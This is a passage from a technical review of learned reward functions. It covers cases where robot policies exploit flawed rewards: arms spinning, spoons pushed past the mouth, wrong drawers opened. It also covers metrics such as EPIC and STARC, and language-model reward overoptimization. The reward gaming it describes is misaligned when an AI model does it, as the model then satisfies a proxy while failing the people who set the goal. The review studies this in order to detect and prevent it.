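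A reward learned by comparing demonstrations with random behavior can be useful even when it correlates weakly with the true reward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trained one of its rewards to prefer expert demonstrations to random runs. This worked better than comparing the demonstrations with other imperfect runs. In Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, policies came close to expert performance despite low correlations. In Ant, the correlations were high but the policies performed poorly. Since the demonstrators were experts, these results provide little evidence about extrapolating from poor demonstrations.

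Other researchers train on failures that are more specific than random behavior. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million robot and human recordings, each paired with a written instruction. The model learns to rank successful attempts above real failures, videos of the wrong task, and videos that partly run backward, as if the robot were undoing its work. The instruction specifies which task the person wants, which a noise level cannot do.

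Liang and colleagues' tests of Robometer also show that a model's predictions can correlate closely with elapsed time even when it ranks attempts poorly by quality. A version trained only to predict progress through successful videos had a correlation of 0.93 with elapsed time, but its ordering of failed, mediocre and successful attempts had an agreement of only 0.31 with the correct one, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on comparisons and failures raised that agreement to 0.64, while the correlation with time barely changed, at 0.94. With the full model as its reward, a real robot arm improved its success rate on one task from 20 to 85 percent within 45 minutes of practice.

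## Accurate rewards that produce bad behavior in reaching, feeding and scratching

A learned reward can rank nearly every pair of runs correctly and still lead a robot to do something useless. Tien and colleagues got mixed results when they retested HalfCheetah, but found clearer failures in three other simulated tasks. They use the term reward misidentification for cases where a reward predicts held-out rankings well but a policy that optimizes it does badly under the true reward.

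### Three tasks and 52,326 comparisons

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target. The true reward at each step is the negative of the remaining distance, minus a penalty for large torques. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. The true rewards for these two tasks have more terms, such as those for food landing on the floor and for how hard the robot presses on the patient.

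As in the HalfCheetah retest, the researchers trained an expert on the true reward and recorded it at different noise levels. The largest dataset for each task contained all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 runs. In each pair, they labeled the run with the higher true return as better, whereas D-REX infers the order from the noise. They tested each learned reward on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs and then trained a policy on that reward.

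The table compares this policy, the learner, with the expert, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return: learner / expert | True return: learner / expert | Success rate: learner / expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

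In all three tasks, the learner has a higher learned return than the expert, so the rewards are the problem, and better optimization would not lead back to the expert's behavior. If training had failed to find a good policy, the expert would have the higher learned return, as it did in HalfCheetah with the largest dataset.

More comparisons raised test accuracy in every task but did not reliably improve behavior. In Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised accuracy from 93.9 to 96.6 percent and the success rate from 4 to 10 percent, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In Feeding, the success rate rose from 5.7 to 60.3 percent, while in Itch Scratching it never got above 1.3 percent.

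### Spinning, overshooting and flailing

To find the causes, Tien and colleagues measured how much the learned reward changes at every step of a run when each input changes slightly. They took this technique, called a gradient saliency map, from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, in which Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) warned that learned rewards can depend on features that accompany success without causing it. In their example, a car's dashboard light comes on during braking, and a network may learn to reward braking when the light is on, which would probably produce an unsafe driver.

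In Reacher, the learner folds its arm and spins it very fast. Faster joints were associated with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the network gave joint speed a small positive weight. This weight has little effect on the rankings at ordinary speeds. But a spinning arm moves much faster than any arm in the data, and a small weight multiplied by a high enough speed can outweigh the distance to the target. The network correctly ranked a run in which the arm folded without spinning below one in which it reached the target.

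In Feeding, the error involves an input that does matter. The network receives the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. Call this d, the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, which is negative once the spoon has gone past. The right reward falls as the absolute distance grows, so it might be −|d|. In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approaches from the front, where −|d| and −d are identical. A spoon 10 centimeters in front of the mouth gets −10 from both, but at 20 centimeters past the mouth, −|d| gives −20 and −d gives +20. The network learned something close to −d, so the learner moves the spoon toward the back of the patient's head. It still succeeded in 60.3 percent of runs, perhaps because the spoon often delivered the food on the way.

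The Itch Scratching network had the same error with signed distance and also gave too much weight to the commands for two of the arm's joints. The learner keeps the tool near the itch while turning the last section of the arm in circles, which earns a high learned reward but almost never scratches the itch.

### What this implies for poor demonstrators

As in the HalfCheetah retest, the training data included the expert's noise-free runs, so these failures do not require a poor demonstrator. Extrapolating from poor runs is harder, because the learned reward has to be right about good behavior absent from its training data, as well as about the strange behavior that an optimizer might find. Tien and colleagues' networks failed even though their data included the good behavior.

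However, none of the rewards in these experiments came from suboptimal demonstrations alone, so they do not show how often T-REX or D-REX would fail in these tasks. Worse demonstrations are not always less informative. A clumsy demonstrator who sometimes pushed the spoon past the mouth would provide the evidence that the Feeding data lacked, as long as somebody ranked those runs low. Generating runs with noise does not seem to have caused the failures, since results in Reacher were no better with runs from saved copies of a partly trained policy, the kind of data T-REX uses.

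### Irrelevant inputs, wrong labels and hidden food

Eight of the Reacher network's 13 inputs, including the joint speeds, have no direct effect on the true reward. Removing all eight greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers put more of them back. In Feeding, removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the signed distance is a relevant input. Larger networks did not reliably help either. In Reacher, performance with the largest dataset rose at first as the network grew, then dropped below that of the smallest network.

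Errors in the labels made the problem worse. In one test, the simulated judge followed the Bradley–Terry model, so it made most of its mistakes on pairs with similar returns. Fewer than 3 percent of the labels were wrong where Tien and colleagues counted them. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policy did far worse. This is surprising because the ranking loss assumes this kind of judge. T-REX had tolerated errors in about 15 percent of pairs in Hopper, so tolerance for label errors in one task is weak evidence of tolerance in another.

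Hiding relevant information from the reward network hurt performance the most. With all the relevant inputs, a learned reward for Feeding led to a success rate of 97.3 percent. Without the inputs that track the food, the rate was 4.0 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 percent of the time even though it could not observe the food. The reward network therefore needs information about the food that the policy can do without.

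The 97.3 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the 60.3 percent in the main results, where the network also had all the relevant inputs. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but its direction is clear.

Itch Scratching shows that having the right inputs may not be enough. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since its last contact, and does not press too hard. The network's inputs, which included the tool's previous position and force, were sufficient to determine this. It still failed with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added an input, "scratched", indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratch. But anyone who can define that input has already specified much of the goal, so the improvement is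 weak evidence of what a network can infer from rankings.

### Calm water instead of the goal

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid-world tasks in which a misleading feature accompanies success. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. In most recorded runs the agent stops at the goal, so calm water is a good sign of success. A network that rewards calm water can rank these runs well, but a policy that optimizes this reward can earn it by standing still anywhere.

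The researchers limited low-return runs to 10 percent of the data to imitate settings where failures are expensive. Poor demonstrations might help here, because an agent that often stops in the wrong place shows that calm water is not enough.

Their remedy, IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), keeps a sorted list of runs. It selects the run whose position, once known, would most reduce the network's uncertainty, then requests enough comparisons to place that run in the list. Placing a run also determines how it compares with every other run on the list, so a few questions yield many comparisons.

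With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning in all six tasks. In a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0, compared with 8.7 and 12.8 for ordinary learning. Ordinary learning varied more because it sometimes found the right goal and sometimes the misleading one. Over 25 repetitions, it failed six times and IMPEC failed twice. These differences are encouraging but statistically weak. Each task had only five training runs per method, and only one of the six improvements had a p-value below 0.05. In a separate test, ordinary learning needed 1,500 comparisons before its results varied as little as IMPEC's did with 300.

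### Telling the learner what matters

If irrelevant features cause the trouble, a person could say which features are relevant. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives a robot demonstrations along with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model decides which of 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the instruction. During training, the method randomly changes the other numbers and penalizes the reward network if its output changes.

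The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a method that gave the network the instruction as an input. With demonstrations on a real robot arm, the gap between the trajectories it selected and the best available ones was 44.8 percent smaller. The method would probably help with Reacher's joint speeds. It would not correct the Feeding reward, because listing the spoon's position as a relevant feature does not specify that moving the spoon past the mouth is bad.

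A preference given with a reason is more informative than the preference alone. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* with a robot that must handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for each task, the larger cube always had the same color. On the picking task, an ordinary image-based reward network chose correctly in 83.3 percent of comparisons, but in only 16.7 percent after the researchers swapped the colors. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the network had mostly learned to judge by color rather than size.

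Their method, ReCouPLe, converts a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the network's internal representation. It trains the network to account for the preference using that direction and discourages it from using anything else. Accuracy after the swap rose to 70.7 percent when the method was combined with a second task in which the larger cube had the other color, and to 96 percent with four tasks. An ordinary network trained on the same two tasks still scored 16.7 percent, so the second task alone did not help.

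In a related test that used measurements instead of images, collecting more preferences made little difference to ordinary networks. When the preferences came with reasons, accuracy rose with the number of comparisons, reaching 91.3 percent at 2,000 per task. The researchers generated the reasons automatically and assumed they were reliable, but a person who has trouble performing a task may also have trouble explaining why one attempt is better than another.

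Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, use differences between demonstrators instead of language. A reward learned from several experts' pooled runs can reflect their individual habits, so the method favors features that indicate good behavior in the same way for every expert. Policies trained on the resulting rewards performed better when the simulated physics changed. But the method assumes nearly optimal experts, and comparing demonstrators cannot reveal a mistake they all make.

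### Asking about the learner's own behavior

A person who saw the spinning arm would presumably rank it last, so adding the learner's own runs to the comparisons might correct the reward. Tien and colleagues tested this by alternating between policy training and new comparisons. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten runs of the current policy, compared them with one another and with the original runs, and trained both the reward and the policy a little further. The rewards still had very low test error, and the policies still performed poorly. The researchers call the test preliminary, and other schedules might work better. But it shows that adding the learner's own runs doesn't guarantee a good policy, even when every new label is correct.

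Which questions the learner asks may matter more. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues for controlling the relevant factors when collecting preferences about language-model answers, because users' hidden goals can affect both what they ask and how they rate the replies. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method that detects which features a person taught poorly and requests more demonstrations of them. But a person who found those features hard to demonstrate the first time may well struggle again.

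In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same researchers (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) therefore replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. They keep what the robot learned about features the demonstrations taught well, treat the weights of poorly taught features as unknown, and assume that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The robot then tends to ask about pairs of trajectories that differ in the poorly taught features. In simulation, after five questions, the selected trajectories had a true reward that was an average of 13 percent better than with standard question selection.

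Telling the person which feature to focus on also helped in a study with 12 participants. But in simulation, when only one feature was poorly taught, focusing every question on it helped at first and later made the results worse. The answers showed how the person felt about that feature but not how much of another feature they would give up for it.

The researchers supplied the short list of candidate features for the rewards behind these results. They also told participants what the robot's objectives were and scored the learned rewards against those objectives. The study therefore tested whether people could communicate a goal they were given, not whether the method could infer people's own goals.

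### A rising success rate and the wrong drawer

The low success rates in Tien and colleagues' tasks at least make the failure visible. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that became more common even as the success rate rose. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle of several drawers, using the video-based reward model Robometer. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. Training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

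Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all runs was 0.32. It looks accurate overall because most failures accomplish very little and score low. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard model of optimization that penalizes moving far from the starting policy:

new probability of a run ∝ old probability × exp(score / β).

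A smaller β means stronger optimization. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the runs it can replace, even if it scores lower than success. For example, if every run received the average score for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to about 30 percent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to about 23 percent, while runs that accomplish little would become less common.

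The effect also appeared on a physical robot. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent after training on Robometer and 10.0 percent after training on the completion measure.

Using the model, one can check a reward before training by running the starting policy, labeling the outcomes, and seeing whether any type of failure scores above the runs it competes with. The check was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it correctly predicted that the robot would stack the wrong cube more often. The rate of that error rose from 20 to 69 percent of runs.

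Luo and colleagues also found a fix for training in simulation. After each run, they returned every object the instruction did not mention to its original position, rendered the images again, and scored the new images instead. Opening the wrong drawer then earned almost no extra reward, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points while success rose by 14.1.

The check works only if the starting policy already makes the mistake often enough for someone to label it. In Reacher, the learner spun at speeds that were not in its training data, so scoring the runs collected before training might not have revealed the problem.

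## Measuring reward distance, and why the states sampled matter

In Reacher, a learned reward ordered 96.6 percent of test pairs correctly but still made the arm spin. Correlating the learned reward with the ground-truth reward over a set of recorded steps is a more direct check than test accuracy. But two rewards with a low correlation can still lead to the same best behavior.

### Shaping

The usual reason is shaping, in which a designer picks a number Φ(s), the potential, for every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose a robot can stand on the left or the right side of a room, with potentials of 0 and 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Moving right adds 9 to the reward. Moving back one step later subtracts 10, which is discounted to 9, so the round trip adds nothing. Over an endless run, the discounted extra terms add up to minus the potential of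 the starting state, which no policy can change. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that shaping never changes the best policy.

Shaping can make two reward functions that agree look nearly unrelated. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, used a task in which an agent must reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. On random behavior, the correlation between the ground-truth reward and a shaped version of it was only about 0.18. Yet policies trained on the shaped version did slightly better than those trained on the original, presumably because the shaping helped guide them to the goal.

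### From correlation to distance

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a reward distance that ignores both shaping and scale. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and compute it as follows:

1. Remove the shaping by replacing the reward for each transition with

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

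   where A is a random action and S and S′ are random states drawn independently.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

In the room, if the true reward is zero everywhere, the robot receives only the shaping terms. The average reward is 4.5 for transitions that start on the left side, −5.5 for those that start on the right, and −0.5 overall. The first step therefore changes the reward for moving right from 9 to 9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.

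| Correlation | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 | 0.158 | 0.354 | 0.707 | 1 |

On this scale, a distance of 0.707 means the two rewards are uncorrelated, and larger distances mean they are negatively correlated. Applying the same conversion to the runner's correlations gives a distance of 0.05 over the three demonstrations, 0.707 over speeds 1 to 9, and 0.99 over speeds 5 to 9.

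### Single steps and whole runs

The T-REX plots and SSRR's correlations compare the returns of whole runs, whereas EPIC compares the rewards of individual steps. Putting SSRR's correlation of 0.970 in Ant into EPIC's distance formula gives 0.122, but this isn't an EPIC distance, because the correlation between returns can differ greatly from the correlation between step rewards.

Suppose each run has a quality that both rewards measure equally. Each reward also fluctuates from step to step, with nine times the variance of quality across runs, and the two sets of fluctuations are unrelated. The correlation between the rewards at a single step is then 0.1. Over 1,000 steps the fluctuations mostly cancel out, and the correlation between returns is 0.99. A reward like this ranks recorded runs very well, but an optimizer may be able to find behavior that repeats the steps it overrates.

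Shaping can also distort a correlation between returns if runs start in different states. Gleave and colleagues tested this with an agent that moves along a line toward a target. Two equivalent rewards had an EPIC distance below 0.001 but a return-based distance of 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.37. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the rewards they compared had similar shaping, the return-based distance gave sensible results. Shaping is therefore probably a smaller weakness of the correlations in the robot experiments than the choice of runs.

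### Learned rewards in two mazes

The best evidence for EPIC comes from PointMaze, where a simulated point must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned one reward by regression on the true reward values, another from preferences, and two from expert demonstrations with AIRL, one depending only on states and the other on states and actions.

New policies were trained on each reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The reward distances were measured only in the original maze, using random behavior, expert behavior and a mixture that switches between the two. Returns closer to zero are better.

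| Reward | Distance: random | Distance: expert | Distance: mixture | Return: original maze | Return: new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
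| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Distance ranks the four learned rewards in the same order under all three coverage distributions, and the rewards with small distances produced good policies in both mazes. Distance also closely tracked the policies' shortfall in true return while the rewards were still training. These results are the strongest case for treating distance as evidence, because a policy trained in the original maze would run into the wall in the new one, so testing it there would not show whether its reward was still useful.

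A bad reward can also look good when only a policy is tested. In the original maze, the policy that AIRL trained alongside its state-action reward earned −5.05, slightly more than policies trained on the true reward. A fresh policy trained on the finished AIRL reward earned −30.7. The problem was visible in the reward's distance of 0.894 but not in the first policy's score.

But this was a fairly easy test, because the four learned rewards fall into a good pair and a bad pair that are far apart. None of them was learned from poor demonstrations, and the regression and preference rewards were trained on the same kinds of behavior that the researchers used to measure the distances.

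Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage, the last reward in the table, to defeat these methods. It matches the true reward except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random and expert behavior rarely reach that state, so on both samples Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. The problem shows up only with the mixture, which often gets around the wall and then wanders away from the goal.

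Gleave and colleagues also measured distances on random behavior confined to a small square that did not contain the goal. On this sample, the useless Mirage reward had a distance of 0.00003 from the true reward, almost a perfect match. The regression reward, which had trained near-expert policies, had a distance of 0.705, about what an unrelated reward would have. A demonstrator who never gets near the goal could produce a similarly misleading sample.

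### The condition on coverage

Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper limit on regret. Regret here is the true return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ).

D is the EPIC distance, and ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K describes the coverage and must be large enough that, for every transition, K times its probability in the sample is at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time.

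Suppose γ is 0.99, ‖R‖₂ is 1, and the reward for each step lies between −1 and 1. The returns of two policies can then differ by at most 200. The bound is 1,600 × K × D, so it is informative only if D is below 0.125/K. With perfect coverage, K is 1 and the correlation must exceed about 0.97. If the learner makes some transition 100 times as often as the sample does, K is at least 100 and the correlation must exceed 0.999997. If the learner makes a transition that the sample doesn't contain, no value of K is large enough, and the theorem gives no guarantee. This is the case for the runner at speed 10 when the sample consists of its three demonstrations.

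Any measure of error on the training data has the same problem. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test set can show that a reward is accurate on only one distribution, and optimization necessarily changes that distribution.

Low average error does not guarantee low regret. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth 0, and the bad action makes up 1 in 10,000 recorded steps. A learned reward is correct for the good action but assigns 2 to the bad one. Its average error over the recorded steps is 0.0002, yet the policy that maximizes it always takes the bad action, which is the worst possible result.

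The D-REX guarantee depends on the largest error, which the average error limits only if every possible transition has a reasonable share of the data. If each transition makes up at least a fraction p of the data, the largest error is at most the average error divided by p. In the example, this limit is 0.0002/0.0001, or 2, which equals the error that ruins the policy.

### Closer in training, farther in use

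Tien and colleagues measured the learned reward's EPIC distance to the true reward on two sets of states. One set came from the reward's training data, and the other from the later training of a policy on that reward.

| Difference tested | Learned reward | Distance on reward-training states | Distance on policy-training states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | Larger | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Network size | Smaller | 0.233 | 0.598 |
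| Label quality | Some labels wrong | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Label quality | All labels correct | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Available inputs | Some relevant inputs hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| Available inputs | All relevant inputs visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |

The larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward on the reward-training states, with a correlation of about 0.91. On the policy-training states, its correlation was zero, while the smaller network's was about 0.29. A researcher who chose between them using only the reward-training states would have picked the larger network, which generalized worse.

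Label errors produced the same reversal in Feeding. The reward trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the first set of states and farther from it on the second. This evidence is weaker because the gaps are only about 0.03 and the distances are averages over three training runs, with no measure of spread. All four distances also correspond to correlations of about 0.95 or higher. Yet noisy labels led to a much worse policy, so even a high correlation on states from policy training did not guarantee good behavior.

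Reward distance was better at revealing problems when the reward network lacked relevant inputs. Without information about the food in the Feeding task, the learned reward had almost no correlation with the true reward on either set of states, and the policy usually failed. The training states were enough to reveal this problem, probably because the recorded runs included plenty of spilled food. Distances measured on training data can therefore expose errors that matter throughout the data but miss those that matter only in unusual states.

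The last two comparisons also seem to include the same reward. The reward with correct labels and the one with all relevant inputs both have a distance of 0.165 on the training states, and Tien and colleagues report the same estimate for both of how far policy training moved from the data. If they are the same reward, the change in sample more than doubled its distance on policy-training states, from 0.130 in one comparison to 0.309 in the other.

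To make those estimates, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish steps in the reward's training data from steps taken during policy training. In Feeding, the estimated shift was 4.7 with correct labels and full information, 13.2 with noisy labels, and 45.7 with hidden inputs. Larger shifts went with worse policies in Feeding, but not in every task. In Reacher, with the largest dataset, the shift was slightly smaller with noisy labels than with correct ones.

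### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC has another problem with learned rewards. To remove shaping, it pairs states at random, so many of the resulting transitions are impossible. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. No training data would contain this, so a network's reward for it is arbitrary, and these arbitrary values affect the adjusted reward of every real transition.

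Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to sample next states that could plausibly follow the current ones. To test it, they built a reward that was correct for every possible transition and random for every impossible one. Policies trained on this constructed reward did as well as policies trained on an ordinary shaped reward. In the bouncing-balls task, the constructed reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.642 on random behavior, while its DARD distance was 0.

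The difference also mattered for learned rewards. In their version of Reacher, a reward learned by regression led to a return of 82.3, compared with 32.8 for one learned from preferences. On random behavior, the EPIC distance was 0.182 for the regression reward and 0.165 for the preference reward, so the worse reward appeared closer to the true one. The DARD distances were in the right order, at 0.050 and 0.064, but they correspond to correlations of 0.995 and 0.992. A difference of 0.003 in correlation accompanied a loss of more than half the return, so a small distance alone does not mean the policy will perform well.

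DARD assumes that the environment will behave the same way when the policy is in use. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly when all nearby transitions have similar rewards, as they often do for robots with short time steps. The adjustment then leaves little to compare except noise in the learned reward. This could be a problem in the running tasks, where one step lasts a fraction of a second.

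### Bounds in both directions

EPIC's theorem limits how bad the policy can be when the distance is small, but a large distance doesn't prove that the policy will be bad. The theorem's bound on regret is also relative to the size of the true reward, which may be large even if no policy can change the return by much. Skalse and colleagues addressed both problems with a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison).

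One version removes shaping with a value function, V(s), which gives the expected future return from each state under a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

Here S′ is a next state drawn from the environment, so averaging also removes reward differences that depend on chance outcomes and never affect a policy's expected return. The method then scales each adjusted reward to a standard size and measures the distance between them.

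A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns. A small distance therefore rules out a large loss, and a large distance means that some policy ranks above a substantially better one under the learned reward.

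They compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. When all three measures used the same type of norm, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Another choice of norm raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. STARC is a clear improvement on the other two, but its distance was still an imperfect guide to regret, even though the researchers could use every transition.

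The distance is harder to estimate accurately in larger tasks. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues used sampling to estimate the STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy, and got 0.90 when the correct answer was 0. Their estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71, so the method still ordered the two correctly. But an estimate of 0.90 would be hard to interpret by itself. Also, the theorem is about the exact distance, and an estimate from a narrow set of states may be far from it.

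### When most transitions are missing

Poor demonstrations usually cover only a small part of a task. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) illustrates this with a grid of 100 squares. The grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares, but an agent that can move only to neighboring squares makes fewer than 400 distinct transitions. When EPIC estimates its averages from such a sample, the missing transitions prevent the shaping terms from canceling.

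In one test, shaping the reward should not have changed the adjusted reward for a transition. The adjusted reward's standard deviation across 1,000 random shapings was 0 with every transition available, 2.84 with about a third missing, and 7.36 with about 77 percent missing.

Their measure, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds further averages based on the transitions in the sample, so more of the shaping cancels. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the largest leftover shaping error, relative to a bound on the size of the adjusted reward, is at most one-third of EPIC's limit and half of DARD's. In two simulated tasks, SRRD was better than either at recognizing two shaped versions of the same reward from sparse samples.

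Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from. With hand-written rewards in a grid task, SRRD identified the correct agent 75.8 percent of the time, versus 70.0 percent for DARD and 69.3 percent for EPIC. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, it was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. These experiments test whether a measure can be used to identify similar rewards, not whether a small distance predicts a good policy. SRRD makes better use of a sparse sample, but it cannot detect errors in states the sample leaves out.

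### Which behavior to measure

Outside simulated tasks, there is rarely a true reward to compare a learned reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another instead, reasoning that a result many methods reach is more likely to be correct. This is less convincing when every method learns from the same poor demonstrations. If leaning and distance travelled always rise together in those demonstrations, several methods may learn to reward leaning.

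When a true reward is available, its distance from the learned reward helps assess extrapolation only if the sample includes both behavior that the learned reward encourages and behavior that is good by the true reward. EPIC's bound requires coverage of both, but the D-REX and SSRR comparisons left out the learner's own behavior. Such a sample can miss behavior that scores well on the learned reward but poorly on the true one. A sample with only the learner's behavior may show that the learned reward distinguishes a fast crawl from a slow one, but not whether it ranks an upright run above both.

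Collecting the learner's behavior requires training a policy, which removes much of the speed advantage of these distances. In one test, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training the policies would have taken more than four hours. Once the policy is trained, researchers can also score it directly with the true reward, although the distance can still help explain a low score.

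## What happens when a learned reward is optimized harder

A reward distance describes a learned reward on one fixed set of behavior. A more direct test is to keep optimizing the learned reward while recording the true reward. If further optimization eventually does harm, the true reward will rise and then fall.

### Tracking the true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested harder optimization on nine proxies, or stand-in rewards, that they wrote by hand for four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They increased optimization mainly by giving the policy a larger neural network. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly, at a network size where the policy's behavior changed.

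In one traffic task, the goal was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. Policies with small networks let cars merge from a ramp onto the highway, but policies with large networks kept the highway fast by leaving cars stuck on the ramp. Longer training had a similar effect in Riverraid, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. Pan and colleagues report that most of their proxies correlated strongly with the true reward.

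Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human judge. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of language-model answers, and smaller models learned rewards from these comparisons. The researchers then optimized the learned rewards either with PPO or with best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

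They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose identically and grows as their choices differ. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the gain erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. More comparisons and larger reward models led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

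This is good evidence that a reward learned from comparisons can become harmful when optimized, although the gold score also comes from a learned model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly along simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

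Gains and losses can also occur together. In Luo and colleagues' 2026 drawer experiments, successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common.

### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how common the decline is across many small environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated tasks. They drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, so none of the rewards was learned or written for a purpose. They increased optimization by making the policy less random.

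The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3 percent of the experiments. This figure includes even tiny drops and depends on how the researchers generated the proxies. It shows that such declines are common, but not how often a T-REX or D-REX reward would cause one.

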